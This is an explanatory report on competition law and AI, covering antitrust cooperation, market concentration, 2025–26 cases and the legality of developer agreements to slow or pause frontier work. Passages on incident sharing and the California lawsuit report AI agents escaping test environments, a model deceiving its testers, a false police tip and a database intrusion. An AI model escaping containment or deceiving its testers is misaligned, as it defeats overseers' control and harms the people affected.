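The authorities set out three principles. Fair dealing means that a firm with market power does not use it to shut others out. Interoperability means that AI products and their inputs work with those of other companies. The authorities promised to be sceptical of firms that refuse interoperability on grounds of privacy or security. Choice means that customers can switch, and that authors and publishers have more than one buyer for their work.

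The signatories described their decisions as "sovereign and independent". They agreed to share their understanding of the issues but did not set up joint investigations or a common legal test, so the FTC can still allow a merger that the Commission blocks.

### The partnership inquiries

The G7's competition authorities met in Rome in October 2024 and adopted a communiqué with much the same concerns. The American agencies took part, and Canada and Japan joined. The communiqué was not binding either.

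The FTC had been collecting evidence since January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published a report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. According to *Eyes on AI*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the cloud companies had obtained significant rights to a share of the developers' revenue and some exclusive rights, and the partners shared staff, intellectual property and other key resources. The FTC's staff thought such deals could make it harder for others to get computing power and engineers, and more expensive for a developer to change cloud provider.

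In a simplified example, a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $4 billion of it on the investor's servers. The investor gains a stake in the developer and a guaranteed customer. Another cloud company could offer lower prices and still not win the work until the contract ends.

Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chair of the FTC a few days later, voted to publish the report. But he and his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak dissented from the section on possible harm. They objected that the FTC had studied only three partnerships in about a year, and advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". They disputed the predictions but largely accepted the account of the contracts.

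Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took 15 months to decide whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. British merger law applies when one firm gains "material influence" over another, or later moves to a stronger form of control. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 and had not moved beyond it since, so there was no new merger to examine. The CMA added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

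Malloch, Green and Rudra, of the law firm Linklaters, write that all the British and EU reviews of AI partnerships ended in unconditional clearance. The companies kept their deals, but "clearance" overstates the outcome of the Microsoft case, because the CMA ended its review before considering whether the partnership harmed competition.

### Whether the American agencies still stand by the statement

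Neither American agency seems to have formally withdrawn the statement, but neither has shown much sign of still supporting it. The press release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission*, is now marked as archived and possibly outdated, though that may be routine after a change of government. The G7 competition authorities' meeting in Ottawa in October 2025 is slightly better evidence that their support has weakened. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists delegations from every G7 member except the United States, but gives no reason for the omission.

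American policy has also changed. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that none "unduly burden AI innovation". When Trump withdrew Biden's executive order on competition, the FTC welcomed the decision and criticised the order's "undue hostility toward mergers and acquisitions".

The FTC has departed from the statement most on consumer protection. In 2024 the American and British agencies promised to be vigilant about AI that deceives people. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose tool it had accused of generating false reviews, as Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* explains. According to Common Dreams, the FTC also removed an article called "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" from its website.

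Less has changed on competition itself. White & Case's lawyers think the new administration's basic goals are not markedly different from the old one's. Ferguson wanted the FTC to stop large technology firms from controlling AI start-ups to protect themselves from competition, which is close to the statement's position on partnerships. Both American agencies were looking into AI companies in 2026. They still seem to have many of the concerns of 2024, but they no longer seem to want to express them jointly with Europeans.

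### How to measure concentration

Competition authorities often start with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the market shares, in per cent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It ranges from almost zero, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight. With four firms that hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is

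1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the two smallest firms merge, the new firm has 30 per cent, and the index becomes

1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400.

A merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by twice the product of the merging firms' market shares, in this example 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. The 2023 US merger guidelines, which the Trump administration initially kept, classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100. This merger would meet both conditions, so the companies would have to rebut the presumption.

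A single concentration index for AI would be meaningless because chips, cloud services, models and applications are different markets. Complete lists of market shares are rare, but the combined share of the largest firms is enough to calculate the index's minimum value for a market. This minimum assumes that those firms are equal in size and that tiny companies share the rest of the market.

| Layer | What is known | Lowest possible index |
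|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for GPUs, the main type of AI chip, in 2023 | 8,100 |
| Cloud | The three largest providers had 74 per cent in 2023 | 1,825 |
| Models | 47 developers of language models in April 2026, but no reliable shares | Unknown |
| Applications | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84 per cent of the AI agents sector in 2026 | 2,352 |

The figures for chips, cloud and models come from the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The figure for agents comes from an opinion by France's competition authority, as reported in Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026).

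The chip and cloud figures are three years old, and how the market is defined matters as much as their age. Nvidia's 90 per cent share excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI included those chips in early 2026 and estimated that Nvidia chips provided a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. That would still give an index of at least 3,600, so the chip market is highly concentrated on either measure.

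Whether cloud computing counts as highly concentrated can depend on whether the market is defined as global or national. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 29, 20 and 13 per cent of the world market in the third quarter of 2025. Those shares give a concentration index of roughly 1,400 to 1,600, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. But customers in one country may have fewer realistic options. In July 2025 the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and those two firms alone give an index of at least 1,800.

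### What the index misses

Suppose that, instead of merging, the firm with 20 per cent of the market buys a 40 per cent stake in the firm with 10 per cent. They remain separate companies with separate sales, so the index stays at 3,000. But the investor now earns 40 cents of every dollar its rival makes and has less reason to compete hard against it.

Economists use a modified index for such stakes. If the investor has no say in how the smaller firm is run, the index rises by the stake times the two market shares, or 0.4 × 20 × 10 = 80. If the 40 per cent stake brings full control, the increase is (0.4 + 1/0.4) × 20 × 10 = 580, which is more than the 400 points for a complete merger. This is because a controlling investor can make the smaller firm compete less aggressively, gain customers for itself and bear only 40 per cent of the smaller firm's losses.

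A competition authority can tell little about an investor's influence over an AI company from the size of its stake alone, because the contract may give the investor board seats, exclusive rights or a veto. Market shares don't show these terms, so the authority needs company documents to find them.

Even the modified index covers only firms that sell the same thing. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the model-hosting company Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia makes chips and Hugging Face distributes models, so combining them barely changes the index for either market. But Nvidia could use the site to draw developers towards its own hardware. If new open models always ran first and fastest on Nvidia's chips, a rival chipmaker would find it harder to win customers, even with an equally good product.

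Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that Nvidia has pledged to keep Hugging Face open to all chipmakers, but describes the company as also seeking exclusive arrangements. Someone would have to monitor compliance with the pledge for years, perhaps by comparing how soon new models on the site run well on different makers' chips. Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, which suggests that it values the company for more than its current sales. It could be expecting rapid growth or seeking control over distribution, and internal documents may show which of these motivated Nvidia's managers.

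### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

After the partnership reviews, authorities turned to how large companies treat rivals and suppliers.

| Authority | Company | Concern | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Google | Use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI on terms rivals don't get | Investigation opened in December 2025 |
| European Commission | Google | Rivals' access to Android features and search data | Binding decisions in July 2026 |
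| European Commission | Meta | Rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp | Interim order in June 2026 |
| CMA | Google | Use of publishers' content in AI summaries | Binding conduct requirements |
| US Justice Department | Nvidia | Purchase of Hugging Face | Inquiry, reported in October 2026 |
| FTC | Arm | Control over processor designs while it competes in data-centre chips | Investigation, reported in May 2026 |
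| China's market regulator | Nvidia | Conditions on an earlier takeover | Preliminary finding of a breach, September 2025 |
| Turkey's Competition Authority | Google | AI summaries that may reduce traffic to news sites | Investigation and interim measures, November 2026 |

The details of the EU and British cases come from Malloch and colleagues, the reports on the American inquiries from Bologa, and the Turkish case from Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google’s AI-generated summaries*.

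Competition authorities have each responded differently to Google's AI summaries, which illustrates what "sovereign and independent" means in practice. Publishers that depend on visitors from Google may lose them if readers get the answer from a summary at the top of the page. The Commission is examining whether this is an abuse of a dominant position. The CMA wrote specific rules for Google under a 2024 British law covering the most powerful digital firms, and Turkey immediately ordered interim measures. Google could end up with three sets of obligations for the same product.

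The Commission's July decisions may affect AI competition more directly. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, Google must give rival assistants access to the Android phone features that its own Gemini uses. It must also offer anonymised search data to competing search engines and chatbots on fair terms. These requirements apply the interoperability principle from the joint statement, and existing EU law gave the Commission the power to impose them.

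The Chinese case is harder to separate from trade policy. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls have since stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips, so it may be unable to satisfy both governments. China's regulator announced its preliminary finding of a breach while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, and gave no details.

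### Competition authorities as monitors

Unlike most AI safety institutes, competition authorities can compel companies to provide information. The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a general study without suspecting any of them of breaking the law, and it used this power for its report on partnerships. In a merger review, authorities can ask for board papers, emails and forecasts. The European Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover for false or misleading answers. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about the takeover of WhatsApp.

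Such documents could show what satellites and voluntary reports do not, including who uses which data centre, how much computing power a developer has reserved and whether an investor can see its technical plans. The FTC learned about contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI had not published. The Justice Department may learn from the Hugging Face inquiry how Nvidia expects the market for open models to develop.

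The public learns much less than competition authorities do. The FTC redacted parts of its report to protect business secrets, and most merger files remain confidential. An official who found evidence of a dangerous model in a merger file could not simply pass it to a safety institute, because secrecy laws generally limit how an agency may use material it compels companies to provide.

Most of these inquiries are also one-off studies. The FTC's covered three partnerships, and the market looked quite different a year later. The French authority comes closer to regular monitoring. According to Malloch and colleagues, it published opinions or studies on cloud computing in 2023, generative AI in 2024, AI's energy use in 2025 and AI agents in 2026. If the FTC sent the same questions to the same companies every year and published combined figures, everyone would know better where computing power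 and revenue are concentrated. This would also meet part of Ferguson's objection, since the agency could report changes instead of predicting them.

### The argument over intervention

Critics saw no case for intervention when the joint statement came out. Truth on the Market, a blog on law and economics, called on the American agencies to disavow the statement. The blog relied on work by the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, who found that technically able newcomers could generally get funding, chips, cloud services and data, and that many were entering the markets for models and applications. Barnett considered the partnerships an efficient way to combine what each side had, such as a start-up's researchers and its partner's data centres.

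The blog also criticised the three principles. It called fair dealing a subjective standard that governments could use to favour particular firms. It argued that forced interoperability could help competitors collude and let them benefit from investments they had not made, and that officials are poorly placed to judge how much choice a market should offer. The objection to interoperability is the strongest, because a company that must open its system to rivals may invest less in it, and courts would have to settle many technical disputes. But without access to Android's features, even a rival assistant that is better than Gemini can be less useful on an Android phone.

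The OECD's evidence on models supports the critics. The number of firms developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD counts eight developers that offer the best available quality at a given price, whereas three years earlier there were two. A model usually keeps such a position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

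Customers' bills can rise even when the OECD's index falls, because the index measures the price per token and AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80 per cent but a task needs ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before. Customers may still benefit, because the agent does more of the work.

The OECD is much more worried about the rest of the industry, where it expects growing risks from concentrated inputs, early leads and companies that operate in several layers at once. The five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. Few newcomers can raise such sums, and even OpenAI and Anthropic depend on cloud partners for computing capacity. Developers can compete fiercely over models even when all 47 of them buy chips and servers from the same few suppliers.

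Open models reduce some of the pressure toward concentration, because a firm can build on one without training its own. But firms still need chips, and if one chipmaker controls the main site for distributing open models, these models could increase dependence on that chipmaker. Ten civil society groups made this argument when they asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal.

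Competition among model developers could also weaken. A developer whose models speed up its own research may gain a permanent lead, and the OECD lists such self-improvement among the risks. Another risk is selective access, where a developer offers its most capable model only to chosen partners. Developers sometimes have good security reasons for this, but a bank that is refused a model its competitor can use is still at a disadvantage.

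Overall, the evidence gives authorities little reason to intervene in the market for models, and more reason to look closely at the chips and cloud services behind them and at the phones and messaging apps through which models reach users. High concentration does not prove wrongdoing, as the OECD notes. Nvidia, for example, may hold most of its market because its chips and software are better. The case for action is strongest where a firm uses its position in one layer to block rivals in another, and most current EU cases concern such conduct.

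### Champions, confidentiality and delay

Governments that worry about concentration often want a large AI company of their own. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its two most advanced models for all customers because the US government had barred non-Americans from using them. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) describes how this added to European and Canadian fears of dependence on American firms. That month the European Commission presented plans to boost European AI, and Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest companies.

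A European champion could increase competition in the world market. It might also ask for favours at home, such as permission to buy local rivals, and an authority would find it hard to refuse a company that ministers regard as strategic. American officials suspect that European regulators are biased against American firms. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission has kept bringing cases against American firms, and in July 2026 it fined Google another €890 million, partly for favouring its own services in search results. But each case now carries the risk of a tariff, which makes the mild language of G7 meetings more attractive. The G7's competition authorities met again in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss the inputs to AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French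 Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Confidentiality limits how far competition authorities can cooperate. National authorities within the EU can exchange confidential documents with each other and with the Commission. The American agencies generally need a company's permission to show its merger documents to foreign authorities. Companies often give permission in merger cases because they want all their approvals at about the same time. A company accused of abusing its market power has no such incentive. The Commission and the FTC could therefore each hold evidence about the same contract that the other has not seen.

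Acquisitions of small but important companies can also escape merger review. The Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, and Hugging Face earns less than that worldwide. National authorities can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 when Nvidia bought the Israeli software company Run:ai. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it. An EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will probably find it harder to examine the Hugging Face deal.

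Even when an authority has jurisdiction, its cases are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and chose the remedies in September 2025, by which time AI had become important enough to change the outcome. He barred exclusive distribution deals for Gemini as well as for search, but cited competition from chatbots as a reason not to break up the company.

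The EU passed the Digital Markets Act partly because ordinary antitrust cases took too long. Yet the Commission chose an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case to investigate Google's AI, because this let it examine the company's conduct as a whole. This may lead to a better decision, but it will probably take longer.

Interim orders are the best answer so far to delay. The Commission opened its WhatsApp case in December 2025 and ordered Meta to restore free access for rival assistants about six months later, without waiting for a final decision. This was only the second time it had used this power since 2004. An assistant that can't reach WhatsApp's users for three years may not survive long enough to benefit from a final ruling. However, an interim order can be wrong, and the company subject to it may lose money before it can prove its case.

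## Competition law and agreements between AI developers

Competition law also governs agreements between rivals. If three airlines agree to run fewer flights, fares rise, so courts treat joint limits on output as one of the most serious breaches of competition law. AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety might also be limiting output, and good motives are often no defence.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield described this conflict in *AI and Antitrust* (2021). Safety researchers had suggested that developers cooperate in many ways, from joint research to helping a rival that was close to building advanced AI. Hua and Belfield found that some of these ideas could breach competition law and suggested ways for companies to reduce the risk.

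In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger. Developers could do this voluntarily, under an agreement with each other, through an auditor they all hire, or because a law requires it. The legal risk depends heavily on which of these applies.

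### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons.

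Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a formal pause as illegal per se, without weighing the safety argument for it. That argument might also fail under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of cheap engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company may argue that a restraint makes competition work better, but not that competition is too dangerous for its industry. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not the companies' customers.

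A company that slows down alone does not violate section 1, which requires an agreement. The law is less clear when one company announces a slowdown and its rivals publicly approve. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

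Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint that relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. A day after that, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, which the per se rule would not require.

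The statements alone look like weak evidence of a contract, since companies can agree that an industry should slow down without promising to slow down themselves. The weeks of joint work could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. The companies can also argue that much of what they said was a request for government action. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the lobbyists want a law that would hurt their competitors.

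### What EU law forbids and excuses

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A concerted practice can be looser than a contract. The article's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and an agreement between AI developers to slow development fits this description fairly well. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the prohibition up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

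Article 101(3) excuses an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the companies could do without.
- It does not let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The companies have to prove all four. In principle they can try to do so even for an agreement to limit output, a defence the American per se rule does not allow. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement in which the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe promised to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society, including less pollution, was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The makers could still compete on price and quality.

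### Ways to get clearance

Companies can ask competition authorities for reassurance, or rely on statutes that already protect some kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reviews the American options. These do not cover everything a pause would require.

| Route | What it gives the companies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the US Justice Department | The department's view of a specific plan | States and customers can still sue |
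| New US guidelines on collaboration | Safe harbours, or a promise to apply the rule of reason | Courts do not have to follow them |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing information on cyber threats | Incidents that have nothing to do with cybersecurity |
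| Informal guidance from the European Commission | Its view of a new legal question | Courts can disagree |
| A law that requires the conduct | No agreement for anyone to challenge | Whatever the companies still settle among themselves |

A business review usually takes months, but in March 2020 the American agencies promised to answer questions about joint work on COVID-19 within seven days. They could make the same offer for joint work on AI safety without a new law.

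Since 2004, companies in Europe have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the conditions of Article 101(3). Constantin (2026) concludes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. That is true of a formal waiver, but the Commission sometimes writes guidance letters on new questions, and a joint AI slowdown would certainly raise new questions.

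The American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) argued that legal uncertainty hurts small firms most, because they can least afford an investigation, and cited joint benchmarking of AI models as an example. Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and listed information-sharing among their concerns, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, a note from the law firm Wiley. States can sue even if the federal agencies decide not to.

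Bringing back the old guidelines would not be enough. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF regrets the loss of their "safety zones". But the general zone covered only companies with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent, and it excluded agreements that are illegal per se. A safety agreement is most useful when nearly every leading developer joins, and their combined share would then be far above 20 per cent.

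### Sharing incident reports

Suppose four developers agree to tell each other within 72 hours when one of their models escapes its test environment. They do not promise to delay or withhold anything. An American court would apply the rule of reason, and the developers would have a strong case, because a company that learns how a rival's model escaped can fix the same weakness in its own.

An incident report can reveal a developer's commercial plans. A report that an agent used a particular flaw to escape is useful to every developer, but if it adds that the agent was running on a model planned for release in March, three competitors also learn when to expect a new product. The Commission treats exchanges about companies' future plans as especially suspect because rivals can use them to coordinate without signing an agreement. The developers could send their reports to an independent body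 that removes names, dates and commercial details before passing them on.

The exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity law would probably cover technical details of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not clearly cover information about a model that deceived its testers without attacking a computer system. The exemption is temporary, and it lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025. Even so, developers should be able to share incident reports lawfully in both places if they keep the reports narrow.

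### A common evaluation before release

If the same developers agree to run a common set of tests on every new model before release, and each decides for itself what to do with the results, the agreement resembles an ordinary technical standard. American courts usually apply the rule of reason to such standards. The Commission's guidelines treat them favourably if anyone can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms.

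OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared scrutiny over unreleased ones. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep those private, so it is unclear how much competition law held them back. Anthropic has asked for more clarity on antitrust, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

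The legal risk rises if the developers promise not to release a model that fails a test, because each would then give its competitors some say over its products. The risk rises further if one developer's failed test obliges the others to stop work on similar models, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Letting a shared auditor decide would lower the risk, but Felstead notes that one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output.

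Companies can also use a safety standard against a competitor. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its model code. Eight years later the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws could apply to such conduct. A test that four large developers write together could similarly disadvantage open models, for example by requiring a developer to show that it can withdraw a model after release.

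### A wait before a new model helps build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants Congress to require this, but suppose developers instead agreed to it among themselves.

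In the United States, the developers could argue that a court should apply the rule of reason, because the agreement restricts only one research tool and does not stop anyone from selling a model. Customers would reply that the agreement's whole purpose is to delay better products. The Justice Department made a similar argument in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled the case. In Europe, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

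A judge could find it persuasive that this agreement would hold back a technology that might endanger the public, whereas those agreements held back one that protected it. But under both laws the inquiry starts with what the companies agreed not to do, and here they would have agreed to improve their products more slowly.

Article 101(3) would give the companies a better chance. To meet the first condition, they would have to show that a slower pace leads to safer progress. The second is hard to prove. If waiting reduced the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth a billion dollars, but nobody can prove a reduction of that size. For the third, they could argue that any company that waited alone would lose ground. The fourth may be the easiest to meet, because the companies would still compete on price, quality and customer service.

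A joint wait by developers is therefore legally risky in the United States and of doubtful legality in the EU. It would also be hard to make the wait both effective and safe from lawsuits, because developers would want written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, and as Felstead points out, those features prove that an agreement exists.

### Why a legal mandate changes the analysis

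If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 75 days, each company would be obeying the law, not an agreement with competitors, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply. The result in Europe would be similar, because Article 101 covers only what companies decide for themselves.

The law would have to settle details such as how long the wait lasts, which models it covers and who decides in doubtful cases. If it told the developers to meet and choose the period, their choice could again count as an agreement between competitors. Informal government encouragement would not be enough to protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that they could fix prices because federal officials had known and approved. The White House accord, which creates no legal duties, would probably give its signatories no more protection.

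Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five elements Amodei proposes for such a law. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block a release or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The fourth element is the waiting period, and the fifth would stop companies from training or deploying more capable models unless safety and security had kept pace. States could pass stricter laws. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

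Anthropic has taken some steps alone, which it may do without anyone's permission. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on new capabilities. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Competition law would also allow Anthropic to wait 90 days instead of 14, but it would then lose more ground to its competitors.

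Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait for each model generation absurdly short. If a system that nobody could control were six generations away, the waits would delay it by only 84 days, and the legal version would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers this line of argument by saying that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

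### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they regulate. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's ideas to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

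Sacks had already argued in August that a federal regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In his view, models would wait for approval while China, which would not accept the same limits, moved ahead. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished but to ask for nothing in return, and that he preferred to rely on product liability. Liability avoids approval delays and favours nobody, but it applies after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

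Compliance costs support the charge of regulatory capture. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would equal 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Amodei would exempt companies well behind the frontier, which would protect most small firms, but a small firm that caught up with the leaders would have to meet every requirement at once.

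The waiting period would be harder on developers of open models, because anyone can use a model's weights for AI research as soon as they are published. To make the wait effective, the law would have to delay publication by 60 to 90 days, while a company that keeps its weights private could sell access to its model in the meantime. Lawmakers could exempt open models that are no stronger than the closed ones already on sale, since these would do little to speed up frontier research.

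But it would be odd for a market leader that only wanted protection to ask for the waiting period, because the company with the strongest model has the most to lose when it can't use that model in its own research, and its competitors get time to catch up. The power to block releases is easier to abuse, particularly if the tests come from a few large developers or their former employees. The charge is therefore a good reason to have independent testers and exempt weaker models, but not to reject the whole plan.

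Some supporters of strict regulation are also suspicious of an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for one "a ruse". An exemption would let the companies decide among themselves how far to slow down, whereas a mandate would leave that to the government. Congress may be more willing to act after Democrats won back control in the November elections. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

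### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models. They sued under section 17200 of California's business code, known as the Unfair Competition Law. Plaintiffs mostly use this law to protect consumers, despite its name. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a judge can order a company to stop them.

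Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which the company discovered only days later. It also lists the false tip to the Philadelphia police and an intrusion into an Australian health database. The practices it calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs also quote the companies' warnings. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' argument that no other industry may treat unsafe products "as inevitable". As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

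A court seems unlikely to order a complete halt. California's legislature passed SB 53 to regulate frontier models through disclosure, and the companies will probably argue that a judge should not ban what lawmakers chose to regulate. An order would also cover only these defendants, so developers in China could continue. A narrower order is easier to imagine, such as one requiring better containment before a company tests its agents.

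Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business are defending two lawsuits, one alleging that they slowed AI development together and the other that they have not stopped it. The claims are legally compatible because, if a court ordered all four to stop, they could comply without an agreement among themselves.

### A few large developers or many small ones

Monitoring is easier when there are few developers. If each needed six embedded evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, four developers would need 24 and 40 would need 240. When developers check each other, the number of pairs that have to trust each other grows even faster, from six with four companies to 780 with 40. Large companies can also pay for a security team and delay a product more easily than a start-up that will run out of money in six months.

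But the same conditions make it easier to run a cartel. Companies can keep prices high more easily when there are few of them, each can see what the others are doing, and they can punish any company that breaks the agreement. A group of developers that could enforce a pause could also use its meetings to agree on prices or on which customers to serve. Government officials could attend the meetings and keep a record, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

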